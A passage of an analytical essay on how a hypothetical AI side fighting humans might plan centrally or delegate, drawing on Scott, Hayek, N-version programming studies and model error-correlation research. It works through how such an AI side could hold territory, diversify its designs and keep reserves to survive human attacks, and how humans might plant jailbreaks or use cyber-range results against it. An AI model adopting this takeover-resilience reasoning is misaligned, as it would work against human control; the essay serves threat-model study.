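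The first crop, which could take 80 years to mature, reversed the decline in the wood supply and made so much money that few foresters wanted to return to mixed planting. Forestry schools in other countries adopted the German methods. But the second crop grew less well, and Scott quotes an estimate that pure spruce lost 20 to 30% of its production over two or three generations.

The first spruces had grown well partly because they were using up nutrients that the old forest had built up in the soil. By clearing dead wood and underbrush, the foresters had also removed the habitat of many insects and birds that help renew soil. They later put up nesting boxes, reintroduced spiders and raised ant colonies, but they kept planting a single species.

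Pests and storms also did more damage in the uniform forests, much as blight did in America's uniform corn. The loss of nutrients was a different kind of failure, because it would have happened without any pests and even if the foresters had planted only healthy trees. They had measured wood and assumed that the soil would stay fertile.

Scott calls the long-run results catastrophic, which may be too strong. A fall of 20 to 30% from an unusually good first crop is a serious loss but not a collapse, and the overcut forests that the spruce replaced had been declining too. He also says Germans coined the word *Waldsterben*, or "forest death", for the worst cases. But the botanist Otto Kandler traces the term to the early 1980s, when several researchers claimed that air pollution was killing forests across central Europe. A decade of research then contradicted that claim.

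In the case of AI, the delay is more worrying than the size of the loss. The damage to the forests took about a century to show clearly, and for most of that time the foresters had excellent evidence that their plan was working.

### The Tanzanian villages

Tanzania tried to simplify where people lived. In 1967 its ruling party called on scattered farmers to form socialist villages voluntarily, a policy known as *ujamaa* (roughly "familyhood"). According to Lal's *Self reliance and the state* (2014), the policy had become compulsory resettlement by 1973. African Arguments' *Tanzania* (2020) cites Scott's estimate that the government forcibly moved at least five million people. Officials burned down homes and whole settlements to make people leave, and many of the new villages were badly planned and had poor sanitation.

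Tanzania exported 540,000 tons of surplus maize in 1970 and imported 300,000 tons in 1974, according to the political scientist Mahmood Mamdani, who blames the government for forcing people to move into villages. But compulsory resettlement had only recently begun by 1974, and severe droughts hit several regions between 1974 and 1976, so we can't tell from the maize figures how much of the shortage the policy caused. Gerlach, in *Tanzania*, describes effects that drought explains less well. The soil around the villages became exhausted and yields stagnated. Established local elites also took over the village administrations and obstructed collective farming, so the government didn't get the kind of agriculture it wanted, even though it had moved the people.

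The policy did achieve another of its aims. *State Building in a Diverse Society* (Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 80% of the rural population lived in planned villages within a few years. At the same time, the government rewrote the school curriculum to teach children to think of themselves as Tanzanians. Carlitz and colleagues compared people who were of primary-school age during the policy with people slightly too old or too young, across districts with more and less resettlement. This let them separate the policy's effect from lasting differences between districts and between generations.

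About two decades after the policy ended, the exposed generation identified more strongly with the nation than with their ethnic groups. The effect was 0.23 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra resettlement. They also respected the state's authority more, were more likely to approve of one-party rule, and demanded less democratic accountability.

The plan went badly as a way of growing food but had some success in making a varied population easier to govern, so whether it failed depends on what the planners wanted. An AI side that cared more about control than about people's welfare might consider that a good result, but it couldn't rely on getting it. Mozambique moved about 2 million people into villages and Ethiopia about 12 million, and in both countries the ruling party fell and long conflicts followed.

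### Scott's four conditions

Every modern state simplifies, and most avoid disaster. Scott thinks the worst cases need four conditions at once. The state must have simplified nature and society enough to reorganise them. Its leaders must hold what he calls high modernism, a confident belief that they can redesign society from the centre on scientific lines. They must control an authoritarian government willing and able to force the design on people. Finally, civil society (the associations, communities and press outside the government) must be too weak to resist, as it often is after a war or revolution.

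An AI side that held territory could meet all four conditions. It would have more data than any ministry, and probably the power to act on it. Its confidence would depend on its training, but early victories might increase it. The fourth condition would hold among loyal copies, because none would resist an order from a centre whose goals they shared.

In Scott's cases, resistance often limited what planners could do. People who lived near the German forests kept grazing animals and gathering firewood there despite the plan. In 1427 the city-state of Florence tried to record the name, age and wealth of every inhabitant, and Scott says the attempt failed largely because people were slow to comply. Perfectly obedient copies of an AI would not resist, so a bad order would be carried out fully everywhere.

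Human planners also go wrong because their subordinates deceive them. A local official who has missed a target may report that he met it, to keep his job. An AI copy that shares the centre's goals has no reason to do this, and could report a failure within seconds. The centre might then correct many mistakes before they did much damage. This would work only if the copies noticed the problems, and a copy that had learned to judge a forest by its timber could report honestly for 80 years without mentioning the condition of the soil.

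The economist Brad DeLong doubts that people are better off when a government can't see what they are doing. His *Perhaps. And Sometimes* (Cato Unbound, 2010) describes how, in 542, great landlords were hiring away soldiers whom the Roman state had trained and paid, and using them to bully tenants. One tenant, whose cattle had died, had to call himself his landlord's "wretched slave", although he was legally free. The emperor Justinian couldn't easily stop this, partly because the tenant's landlord had run his bureaucracy. DeLong therefore accepts only that local knowledge "perhaps" and "sometimes" protects people from the state, since it may also protect landlords who bully their tenants.

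In DeLong's example, Justinian had to watch his landlords because they would use any freedom for their own benefit. An AI centre whose copies all shared its aims could let them act on their own with much less risk. Order could therefore make delegation safer, and the AI side wouldn't have to plan everything centrally just because it could.

### Hayek's argument

The economist Friedrich Hayek had given a more general reason to delegate in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Some economists of the 1930s and 1940s thought that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. Hayek replied that no board could ever have that information. He accepted that a group of well-chosen experts might hold the best scientific knowledge. But an economy also depends on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which ship is about to leave half empty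 or which machine is standing idle. Millions of people each have a little of this knowledge, and much of it is soon out of date.

Hayek thought sending reports to the centre would not solve the problem, because anyone who compiles statistics has to treat different things as the same. A report that a region has 1,000 trucks may leave out that 300 of them are on the wrong side of a broken bridge. The person at the bridge knows this, so Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should make the decision.

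That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek argued that prices provide this information. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it. They don't have to know about the mine, and nobody has to give them an order.

An AI side could borrow this method if the centre set internal prices for fuel, chips and repairs, or let its copies trade with each other. If a refinery burned down, the internal price of fuel would rise and copies everywhere would cancel their least valuable trips. Hayek wrote that even a single mind with all the facts would need numerical values like these, because it could not rework the whole plan after every small change.

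Another response is to make the world easier to know. Levy (2010), in *Letters to the Editor*, points out that Scott's planners often succeed in reshaping society until they know much of what they need, whereas Hayek's seem to remain ignorant. An AI side could likewise replace a confusing mixture of old factories and roads with standard ones that it understood completely. It would then depend on having understood what the old mixture was for, which the foresters had failed to do with their forests.

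### What changes if the planner is an AI

The strongest reply to Hayek accepts that he was right about human planners. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that powerful AI weakens both obstacles that made central control impractical. AI can turn local knowledge into data that people can send elsewhere, and it lets a central planner process far more of that data.

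They say AI makes knowledge transferable by reading old paper records, learning a skilled worker's unwritten habits from recordings, and finding patterns that nobody on the spot had noticed. Retailers began moving decisions to headquarters long before modern AI. In the 1980s the biscuit company Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each one would stock.

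Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use a mathematical model to work out when central ownership is better. The simplest case has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. They first agree who will own the cafés. Each then decides how much effort to put into things that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they bargain over the proceeds. A manager who could do well without headquarters can demand more, so ownership affects how much she gains from her effort.

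The result depends on two numbers. The gain from coordination, λ, is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of one. Local autonomy, α, is the share of the one-café value that she could obtain without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to produce more in total if

λ > 1 + 3α

Suppose that some extra effort by one manager would add £600 to what she and headquarters could earn from her café, and that α is 0.2, so she could earn £120 of this on her own. The model divides the proceeds by imagining the three parties joining the business one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and averaging what each party adds on arrival:

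| When the manager joins | Share of the orders | Her effort adds, if she owns her café | Her effort adds, if headquarters owns both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before headquarters | 1/2 | £120 | Nothing, because she has no café |
| When only headquarters is there | 1/6 | £600 | £600 × λ |
| Last | 1/3 | The same in both cases | The same in both cases |

Leaving out the last row, the manager's effort earns her £60 + £100 = £160 if she owns her café, and £100 × λ if headquarters owns both. She therefore has more reason to work under central ownership if λ is above 1.6. Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns both cafés, so centralising is better overall above that value. It can still be better below 1.6 if headquarters' work matters enough. Any gain from coordination would be enough if the manager could achieve nothing alone, but λ would have to exceed 4 if she could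 achieve everything alone.

Hayek's argument can be expressed in the same model. If only the manager of the second café knows how to run it, headquarters gains nothing from owning it without her. The advantage of directing both cafés then no longer affects the first manager's bargain with headquarters, and local ownership is always better. Once AI can record what each manager knows and send it to headquarters, the condition on λ applies again.

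A headquarters with many cafés may not be able to think about them all. If there are N cafés and headquarters can process only K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, processing capacity makes a large difference:

| Cafés that headquarters can process | λ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 12 |
| 50 | about 2.4 |
| 100 | about 1.2 |

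If AI raised the centre's capacity from 10 cafés to all 100, the coordination gain needed to justify centralising would fall from twelvefold to about 20%. The effect is probably smaller in practice than in the model, which includes only complete centralisation and complete decentralisation. A real headquarters could take on the ten cafés it had time for and leave the other 90 to their managers.

The formula also assumes that the managers want to be paid. Shulman's selfless copies would work equally hard whoever owned the café, so the main cost of central ownership in the model would disappear. For a side made of these copies, the choice would depend on how well knowledge can be communicated and how quickly the centre can use it.

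Patel expects the central model in his automated firm to receive what its copies learn almost perfectly. It might absorb this knowledge through written summaries, the numerical representations that models use internally, or changes to its weights. Summaries have the defect Hayek saw in statistics, because whoever writes one has to decide what to omit. The other methods might keep more detail, but the centre would still have to recognise which of a billion details mattered that day.

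### The limits that remain

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect much more centralisation overall, but they accept several limits, including delay. They mention that combat drones may need to respond within milliseconds and that communication links can fail. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip to a centre 5,000 kilometres away takes at least 50 milliseconds. A drone flying at 50 metres a second moves 2.5 metres in that time. An enemy could also jam the link and prevent the drone from getting any answer.

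A second limit is that an AI system learns best from situations that occur often in its data, and may do badly in one that has hardly ever occurred. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect this weakness to shrink as AI improves. Such situations are rare in peacetime, but in a war the enemy would look for situations that the AI side had never met and try to create as many of them as possible.

Local decisions may also work better in turbulent periods, when conditions change faster than a plan can. Finally, contracts remain incomplete even between machines, because nobody can foresee everything that might happen. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that AI systems might make this harder by creating new situations for each other. A local agent therefore needs the authority to act on its own judgement when something unforeseen happens.

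All four limits would probably matter more in a war than in a chain of cafés. But they are reasons to let local copies make decisions, and a side that could trust its copies to pursue its aims would find delegating easier than a human army does. The limits would do the most harm to a side that could delegate but didn't, perhaps because central control had worked well in quieter times.

### An outside test

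Delegation would not help if all the copies misunderstood what made a plan successful. *Seeing Like a State* is largely about planners who had no quick way to discover such a mistake. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel draws on the writer Gwern Branwen to make a related point. A firm's internal planning can be more efficient than a market in the short run, but something outside the firm has to test it. For a company, the test is profit and loss. Patel describes such a test as slower than internal planning but unbiased, and warns that a company that grows too large may drift away from what its customers want. He also thinks better AI might let firms grow much larger before this happens.

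Running more simulations would not replace a real-world test. Patel imagines a central AI that evaluates 1,000 strategies in five minutes. If its simulator does not account for soil wearing out, all 1,000 results will contain the same error, and the strategy that scores best may be the one that wears the soil out fastest.

Scott agrees that profit makes a difference, but trusts it less. He writes that large firms simplify as drastically as states do, except that a firm's simplifications have to make money. Farrell (2007), in *DeLong, Scott and Hayek*, reports that DeLong considers Scott a follower of Hayek who won't admit it, and thinks this leads Scott to blame markets wrongly. Farrell finds Scott's reasons for disagreeing with Hayek at least partly convincing. The German forests support Scott, because they were profitable for a whole generation of trees. The accounts correctly recorded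 the income from the timber but not the loss of the soil that had produced it.

War does supply an outside test. An army that misjudges its enemy loses equipment and ground, and internal reports cannot reverse those losses. How quickly the army learns from them depends on the kind of decision. Suppose that an AI side's usual drone tactic succeeds half the time and a new one would succeed 60% of the time. The side would need to try each about 400 times to be reasonably confident of the difference. At 1,000 skirmishes a day, it could find out within a day and switch every copy of the AI to the better tactic at once, which few human armies could do so quickly.

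Larger decisions provide much less evidence. A side can choose only once which country to attack first, and may not know for years whether it chose well. Success in battle can also mislead, as France's victory over the rebels in Algiers did. A planner who judged that war by the number of rebels captured would have seen steady progress until near the end.

War is also a less reliable test than a market, because the enemy can distort the results. Customers seldom buy a product to mislead the company that makes it, but an army may retreat to draw its opponent into a trap, or hide its losses so that a successful attack looks like a failure. Only the final result of the war is hard to fake, and it comes too late for the loser to use.

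Markets also remove bad plans by letting one firm fail while others carry on. A single AI side would have nothing to replace it if its plan failed, but it could divide its forces among several planning groups, give each a different region, and move resources to the groups that did best. Patel suggests something similar for departments within a firm. Comparing the groups would test their plans faster than waiting for the outcome of the war, though a group could still do well by using up something nobody was measuring.

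Central planning has a better record in war than Scott's cases might suggest. During the Second World War, Britain and the United States rationed goods and told factories what to make, and the Soviet Union, which planned almost its whole economy, was among the winners. One likely reason is that a government at war has fewer aims. It needs shells, fuel and food, and can ignore many of the varied wishes that make a peacetime economy hard to plan. An AI side fighting for survival might have even simpler needs. It might plan a war well but then run the territory it had won badly.

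### Bad plans and exploitable flaws

A planning mistake, such as the one that exhausted the German soil, is an error of judgement and needs no attacker to cause harm. A jailbreak, by contrast, may exist in every copy of an AI for years and do no harm until somebody finds it. An AI fleet could understand the world very well and still obey a malicious input, and making it impossible to jailbreak would not rule out planning mistakes.

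Planners can make the same mistake without having identical minds. The German foresters all used the same tables, and the Tanzanian officials all had the same orders. A side with 100 different AI designs could repeat their mistakes if the centre gave every design the same incomplete figures and target. Different designs might detect different problems, but this would help only if the centre heeded a warning from just one of them.

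Planning mistakes also tend to cause slower or less complete losses than a successful attack on a shared flaw, which could disable most of a fleet in an hour. The spruce plantations declined over generations, and the Tanzanian government survived its food crisis. Most planning mistakes would probably weaken or slow an AI side rather than defeat it, unless they affected something it could not do without, such as its power supply.

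An enemy can still exploit a bad plan once it knows what the planner measures. Suppose an AI side judges a campaign by how many vehicles it destroys, and uses a $100,000 missile on each. Its opponents could build wooden decoys for $1,000 each. The AI side would spend 100 times as much on destroying each decoy as its opponents had spent on building it, while its records showed the campaign going well. This could continue until a copy close enough to see that the decoys were wooden reported it, and the centre changed what it counted.

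## What it would cost an AI side to become more diverse

An AI side able to defeat humans could presumably see the danger of running a single design, and could run several instead. Its systems could differ in design and still share goals. But running several designs protects the side only if they fail at different times, and making them do so has drawbacks.

Suppose the side divides itself into five equally large types, and each has a 1% chance in any month that an enemy finds a fatal flaw in it. The side can fight on as long as it keeps a majority, so it loses if three or more types fall in the same month. If the types' flaws are unrelated, the chance that exactly three fall is

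10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² ≈ 0.00001

because there are ten ways to choose three types out of five. The chance of losing four or five is small enough to ignore. The side would therefore lose about once in 100,000 months, compared with once in 100 if it ran one design.

Now suppose that half of each type's risk comes from flaws that all five share, perhaps because they learned from the same documents. In 0.5% of months, a shared flaw makes all five types fail together. Separate flaws would defeat the side only about once in 800,000 months, so the total risk is still about 0.5% a month, which is only half the risk of running a single type.

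| Share of each type's risk common to all five | Chance per month of losing at least three | Chance per month of losing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 4.9% |
| 1% | 1 in 9,000 | 4.9% |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 3.0% |
| All | 1 in 100 | 1% |

More types would not help much. With nine types, unrelated flaws would destroy a majority about once in 80 million months, but if half the risk were common to all of them, the side would still lose once in 200 months. The amount of risk the types share matters most, and engineers have been trying to reduce it for decades.

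### Programs written separately

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from the same specification without consulting each other. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority result. The method assumes that teams who work separately will make different mistakes.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more, which they thought equivalent to about twenty years of use.

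Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. Given their individual failure rates, we would expect about 126 such cases if the failures had been independent. On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and the shared ones were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but sometimes does when a computer rounds. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but missed one of the possible cases. Programs from both universities shared faults with each other, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as the others.

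Supporters of the method objected, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about the work. Their original conclusion covered only one small program, and they allowed that several versions might still be better than one, though by less than the theory predicted. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later added that minor differences in how programmers work would probably do little to prevent shared failures.

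Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents, which can now write dozens of versions cheaply (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used the same specification and 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language, 48 of which produced a program that passed the 200 trial cases. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

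The same failures often appeared in programs written by different companies' agents and in different languages. Many came from a single error in geometry. The programs had to work out whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, and many calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle can be far larger than the smallest one that contains them.

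Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 cases for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. The worst program failed on 10,469 cases, and the worst group of three failed on 419. If the programs had failed independently, the study's figures imply that an average group of three would have failed on about 0.3 cases in a million. Voting cut failures by a factor of three instead of more than a thousand because it removed most of the mistakes peculiar to one program but left the ones that programs shared.

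A broader test had a similar result. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Changing the programming language or the wording of the request mattered much less than changing the model.

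Different models are therefore worth having for an AI side, but they fall far short of the top row of the table. Both experiments also used randomly generated or ready-made tests, whereas an enemy would look for the cases on which most versions fail.

### Choosing types that fail separately

Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware engineers look for ways several parts could fail together and change the designs to prevent this, rather than relying on chance to make the designs different. An AI side could do the same, but it would first need to know which of its models fail together, and it can't reliably tell this from their names.

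Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two answers, where the right choice was known, and measured how far the models' errors were correlated. Among six leading models, the average correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, and each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but the correlation among their errors was 0.56. Together, the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

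In the example of the five types, the correlation is about 0.5 when half of each type's risk is common to all. If fatal flaws overlap as much as these errors do, one month in 200 is a realistic figure for a side that only buys from several makers. Fatal flaws may not overlap that much, because misjudging an answer is a much milder failure than obeying an enemy.

Other studies also give reasons not to rely on labels. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a Gemma model and a large Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. In *FinGREAT* (2026), a test of how well models classify passages from financial documents, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared 63% of the errors that either made, while two Qwen models shared 64%. Choosing models whose answers differ in meaning would not help either. In *Inferred Generative-Process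 Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, the pairs whose answers were least similar in meaning failed together about as often as the most similar pairs.

*FinGREAT* is more encouraging for the AI side. It tested 44 models on 483 passages, and there were only two passages that every model failed. Two models can share most of their errors without every model sharing them, so a side that tested many candidates might find a few that make up for each other's errors.

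However, the most independent partners may be weaker models. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones. Adding five small models to the six leading ones raised the group from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But a majority vote of all eleven was slightly less accurate than a vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok (91.5% versus 93.3%).

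Measures of diversity can also be misleading. In another test by Hossain and colleagues, a cluster of judges with the same bias tended to vote together, and the researchers changed the answer key so that the cluster was wrong more often. Majority decisions became less reliable, yet the ten judges now looked like six independent ones instead of 3.4. A side that tracked only the average correlation would have thought its variety was improving. A measure such as systemic adversarial robustness, which counts the distinct attacks needed to break a group, better reflects what an enemy would do, but it covers only the attacks somebody has thought of trying.

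Ghanem (2026) explains in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* why buying from a different company adds so little diversity. Two models may share training data, an ancestor model, a training method, or the tools and instructions people give them. Switching vendors changes the training method and perhaps the ancestor, but both companies probably trained on much of the same public text.

He proposes a simple test for a pair in which one model does the work and another checks it. The tester compares how often the checker misses the worker's mistakes with how often it misses mistakes from elsewhere. If it misses 40% of the worker's mistakes and 10% of the others, the ratio is 4, and the checker is much less useful than its general record suggests. A ratio of 1 means the two fail independently.

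Ghanem thinks the best remedy may be a different kind of check rather than another model. For example, a mathematical proof that a program never sends data outside the network doesn't depend on what any model learned in training. But such checks cover only errors that somebody can define precisely. Nobody has a formal definition of being deceived by a captured document, so an AI side would still depend on its models' judgement to guard against that.

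### The cost in data and testing

Designs that differ deeply would need different training data, and data is limited. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why models trained on the same data fail together. The first is chance in the training process, in which case retraining with different random choices produces a model that succeeds. The second is that the data lack the information any model would need to learn the right answer, so retraining doesn't help. The paper proves that, in the worst case, only more data can make the second kind of failure rarer.

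Suppose one situation in 1,000 is of an unusual kind, such as a particular trick by the enemy. A set of 1,000 training examples has a 37% chance of including none of that kind, in which case every model trained on the set would have the same gap. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 examples, and each further tenfold reduction takes about 2,300 more.

If the side has only 5,000 examples for its five types, it could give each type 1,000 of its own. The types would then have independent gaps, but many more of them. For a side that needs a majority, this is much worse than training all five types on all 5,000 examples, because it raises the chance that at least three types have never seen the trick from 0.7% to 26%.

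Dividing the data does protect against poisoning. If an enemy has planted a backdoor in one part, only the types that learned from that part will have it. So the side should divide its data only if it expects poisoning to do more harm than the gaps in what each type knows.

Five designs also need five sets of tests, and a side that can't afford them all has to test each design less. Suppose this raises each design's monthly risk of failure from 1% to 2%. If half of that risk comes from flaws all five share, a shared flaw would defeat the side about once in 100 months, as often as a flaw in one thoroughly tested design would, so the side would gain nothing from the extra designs. If only a tenth of the risk were shared, the side would lose about once in 500 months, and the extra designs would still be worth having.

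Loyalty tests would also take more work. Shulman's owners could test a few copies and trust the rest, but the side would have to test a second design separately to see whether it shared the first design's goals. The second design's failures and evasions might also look quite different.

Models of different designs also need a way to communicate. Identical models can in principle exchange their internal numerical representations directly, but a model with different weights could not use them without translation. With five designs there are ten pairs, so the side would need either ten translation methods or one common format. A common format would take less work, but all five designs would share any flaw in it.

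### What copies gain from being alike

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how well similar minds coordinate when they can't communicate. They asked 16 language models and 301 people to answer 12 open-ended questions, such as naming a city or a colour. Some simply had to give a valid answer. Others would receive a reward only if they gave the same answer as an unseen partner, and a third group only if they gave a different one. The researchers then calculated how often two answers matched:

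| Partners | Same answer, no reward for matching or differing | Same answer when matching pays | Same answer when differing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

When rewarded for matching, copies did more than twice as well as people. This supports the idea that two copies of a model that lost contact in a war could often guess what the other would do. When rewarded for differing, copies got in each other's way about seven times as often as people. If a dozen copies had to hide in different places without consulting each other, several might choose the same one.

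On these averages, replacing copies with different models lowers success at matching by 19 percentage points and raises success at differing by 18, but the balance varied a good deal from model to model. Two copies of Gemma 3 gave the same answer 93% of the time even when differing was rewarded, whereas two copies of DeepSeek-R1 did so only 11% of the time and still matched 75% of the time when matching was rewarded. Models that reason step by step were better at differing than the others and about as good at matching. The experiment dates from November 2025, so today's models may do better at both.

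An organised side could also avoid the trade-off by giving each copy a number. Identical copies clash because they receive identical instructions, but if they agree in advance that copy 1 takes the first hiding place on a list and copy 2 the second, they will never choose the same place. Choosing at random works nearly as well when there are many options. With 100 hiding places, two copies would clash only 1% of the time.

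The AI side can therefore make its copies act differently with very little loss of order. But the numbered copies still share the same weaknesses, so an input that fools copy 1 will probably fool copy 2, even though they are hiding in different places.

### Hanson's reply to Shulman

How much an AI side loses by becoming more diverse depends on how much it benefited from uniformity. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that the benefit is smaller than Shulman supposed. Shulman assumes that coordination brings large gains, that shared values make it easier, and that sharing values has little downside. Hanson accepts that the gains can be huge, especially in war, but doubts the other two assumptions.

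He points out that evolution and human organisations have both produced much more shared loyalty on small scales than on large ones. The parts of one brain share more than the members of a species do, and a team shares more than a nation. If shared values were easy to produce and gave a decisive advantage, you would expect larger groups to have more of them. One possible reply is that nobody has ever been able to copy a loyal person, so the history of teams and nations may be a poor guide to what copies could do.

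Hanson argues that copies would have to change to be useful. Copies that do different jobs adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. After a year, a copy that repairs power lines and one that interrogates prisoners may each have changed in ways that the other's work would undo. If the side instead keeps restarting every copy from one central version, that version may be the best on average across all the jobs but worse at each than a specialist. It would also learn more slowly. Hanson also thinks the copies' values might drift along with their skills, and that finding and correcting the drift could take a lot of resources.

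Current AI models differ from emulations here, because engineers can train one model on the results of many jobs. But a side that specialises its models could still lose some order without becoming much harder to attack. Specialists descended from one base model may differ enough to misunderstand each other, yet keep most of the base model's weaknesses.

Hanson thinks that property, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains that Shulman attributes to shared values. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay for its computing. Human farmers have long lived under a similar rule, since those who couldn't get enough food from their land starved. Emulations would need property rights anyway to stop unrelated emulations from stealing, and Hanson expects that applying the same rules among copies would add little cost.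 In a later addition to his post, he concedes that copies trained for the same work would find it easier to agree on values and could coordinate "a bit better".

If Hanson is right, copies have only a small advantage over strangers with good contracts, which somewhat weakens the claim that order wins. It also somewhat weakens the brittleness objection, because a side that can coordinate almost as well through contracts gives up little when it replaces copies with varied designs, so it need not stay brittle. If Shulman is right, sameness is a great advantage, and a side would lose a lot by giving it up. Anyone who argues that an AI side will be both overwhelmingly well ordered and unavoidably brittle therefore needs Shulman's view of what sameness is worth.

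Contracts are less reliable in war because they depend on somebody to enforce them, and an enemy may destroy the courts or offer a better deal. Unlike a copy that shares the side's goals, a member who fights for pay has a reason to surrender when the side is losing. Hired members would probably also want to know their chances before striking first in Shulman's exchange of bombs. Hanson's argument is therefore more convincing for an economy at peace than for an army. In either case, designs that had different weaknesses but shared the same goals would need fewer contracts.

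### A small reserve of a different design

An AI side could get nearly as much protection against defeat from a small reserve of a different design as from dividing itself into five equal types. Suppose it runs nine-tenths of its copies on its best design and a tenth on an unrelated one, and that each design has a 1% chance of falling in any month, with a tenth of that risk common to both. The side loses everything only if both designs fall together, which happens about once in 900 months. Five equal types with the same overlap would lose their majority about once in 1,000 months. With the reserve, nine-tenths of the side still has all the advantages of being alike.

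If an attack disables an AI side's main design but leaves its computers intact, a small reserve with a different design could load that design onto them and restore the full force in a few days. A small reserve would be much less useful to a human army, which can't rebuild itself from a tenth of its soldiers that quickly. The AI reserve would need backups that the attack hadn't reached, and enough control over the machines to use them. The side would also be weak while the reserve took over, and an enemy who was ready for that moment could do great damage.

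Gaining resilience therefore doesn't require giving up an equal amount of order. Adding a first reserve reduces order only slightly and can remove much of the risk of total defeat, provided that the reserve really is different. Each additional type requires more testing and translation, and helps less, because the shared flaws remain. Some precautions, such as numbering the copies or checking their work with a mathematical proof, require almost no loss of order.

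The trade-off between diversity and order is more direct when the common risk comes from shared information, as it did for the trading agents in the market experiment. To reduce that risk, the AI side would have to give its reserve separate sensors and records and let it reach its own conclusions, and so give up some of the order that was supposed to make the side strong.

The reserve would also need the authority to act on those conclusions, because a corrupted main fleet would ignore its advice. But a reserve with the power to replace the main fleet could also do so by mistake, or because an enemy had deceived it. If the reserve had a 1% chance of being compromised each month, the side would face a wrongful takeover about once in eight years, unless the reserve had to pass a further check, independent of both designs, before it could act.

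## Could humans use the weakness, and are they less exposed?

Even an AI side that runs a single design with no reserve is safe until an enemy exploits one of its shared flaws. Humans would have to find a flaw, get an attack to most of the copies, and do something decisive before the side recovered. Suppose that after finding a jailbreak they need 30 days to plant it in material that most of the copies will read. If the side replaces its model every two weeks, the jailbreak has to still work after at least two replacements. Even if the attack succeeds, humans may have only an hour or two to act before a central repair reaches the copies.

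### Who is better placed to search

Humans have the advantage at present, because AI companies hold their models' weights, can see much of what the copies do, and can run as many tests as they can afford. If an AI side took control of its own machines, humans would have only the copies they had kept or captured, and these might soon be out of date. The AI side could study its opponents more easily than they could study it, because it could buy the software and equipment that banks and power companies use.

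Jailbreaks have also become harder to find. The time government testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a late-2025 announcement by the UK's science ministry, DSIT. The testers could still get round the safeguards of every system they tried. More recently, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

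An enemy can make up for a low success rate by trying many attacks. If each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten would give a 59% chance of at least one success, and 50 would give about 99%. But the attacks would probably not be independent, and a side that monitored its copies might notice the failed ones.

### The Zero Energy test

The best recent evidence on how well AI can search for flaws comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes an attack on the institute's hardest simulated company network, whose designers had not planted any way in. The network had separate areas for ordinary business, administration and research. Each model started on a computer connected to the network, with no login details, and had to obtain a scrambled form of the password for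 the research area's main administrator account.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times and costs, and Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the number of runs:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
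| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

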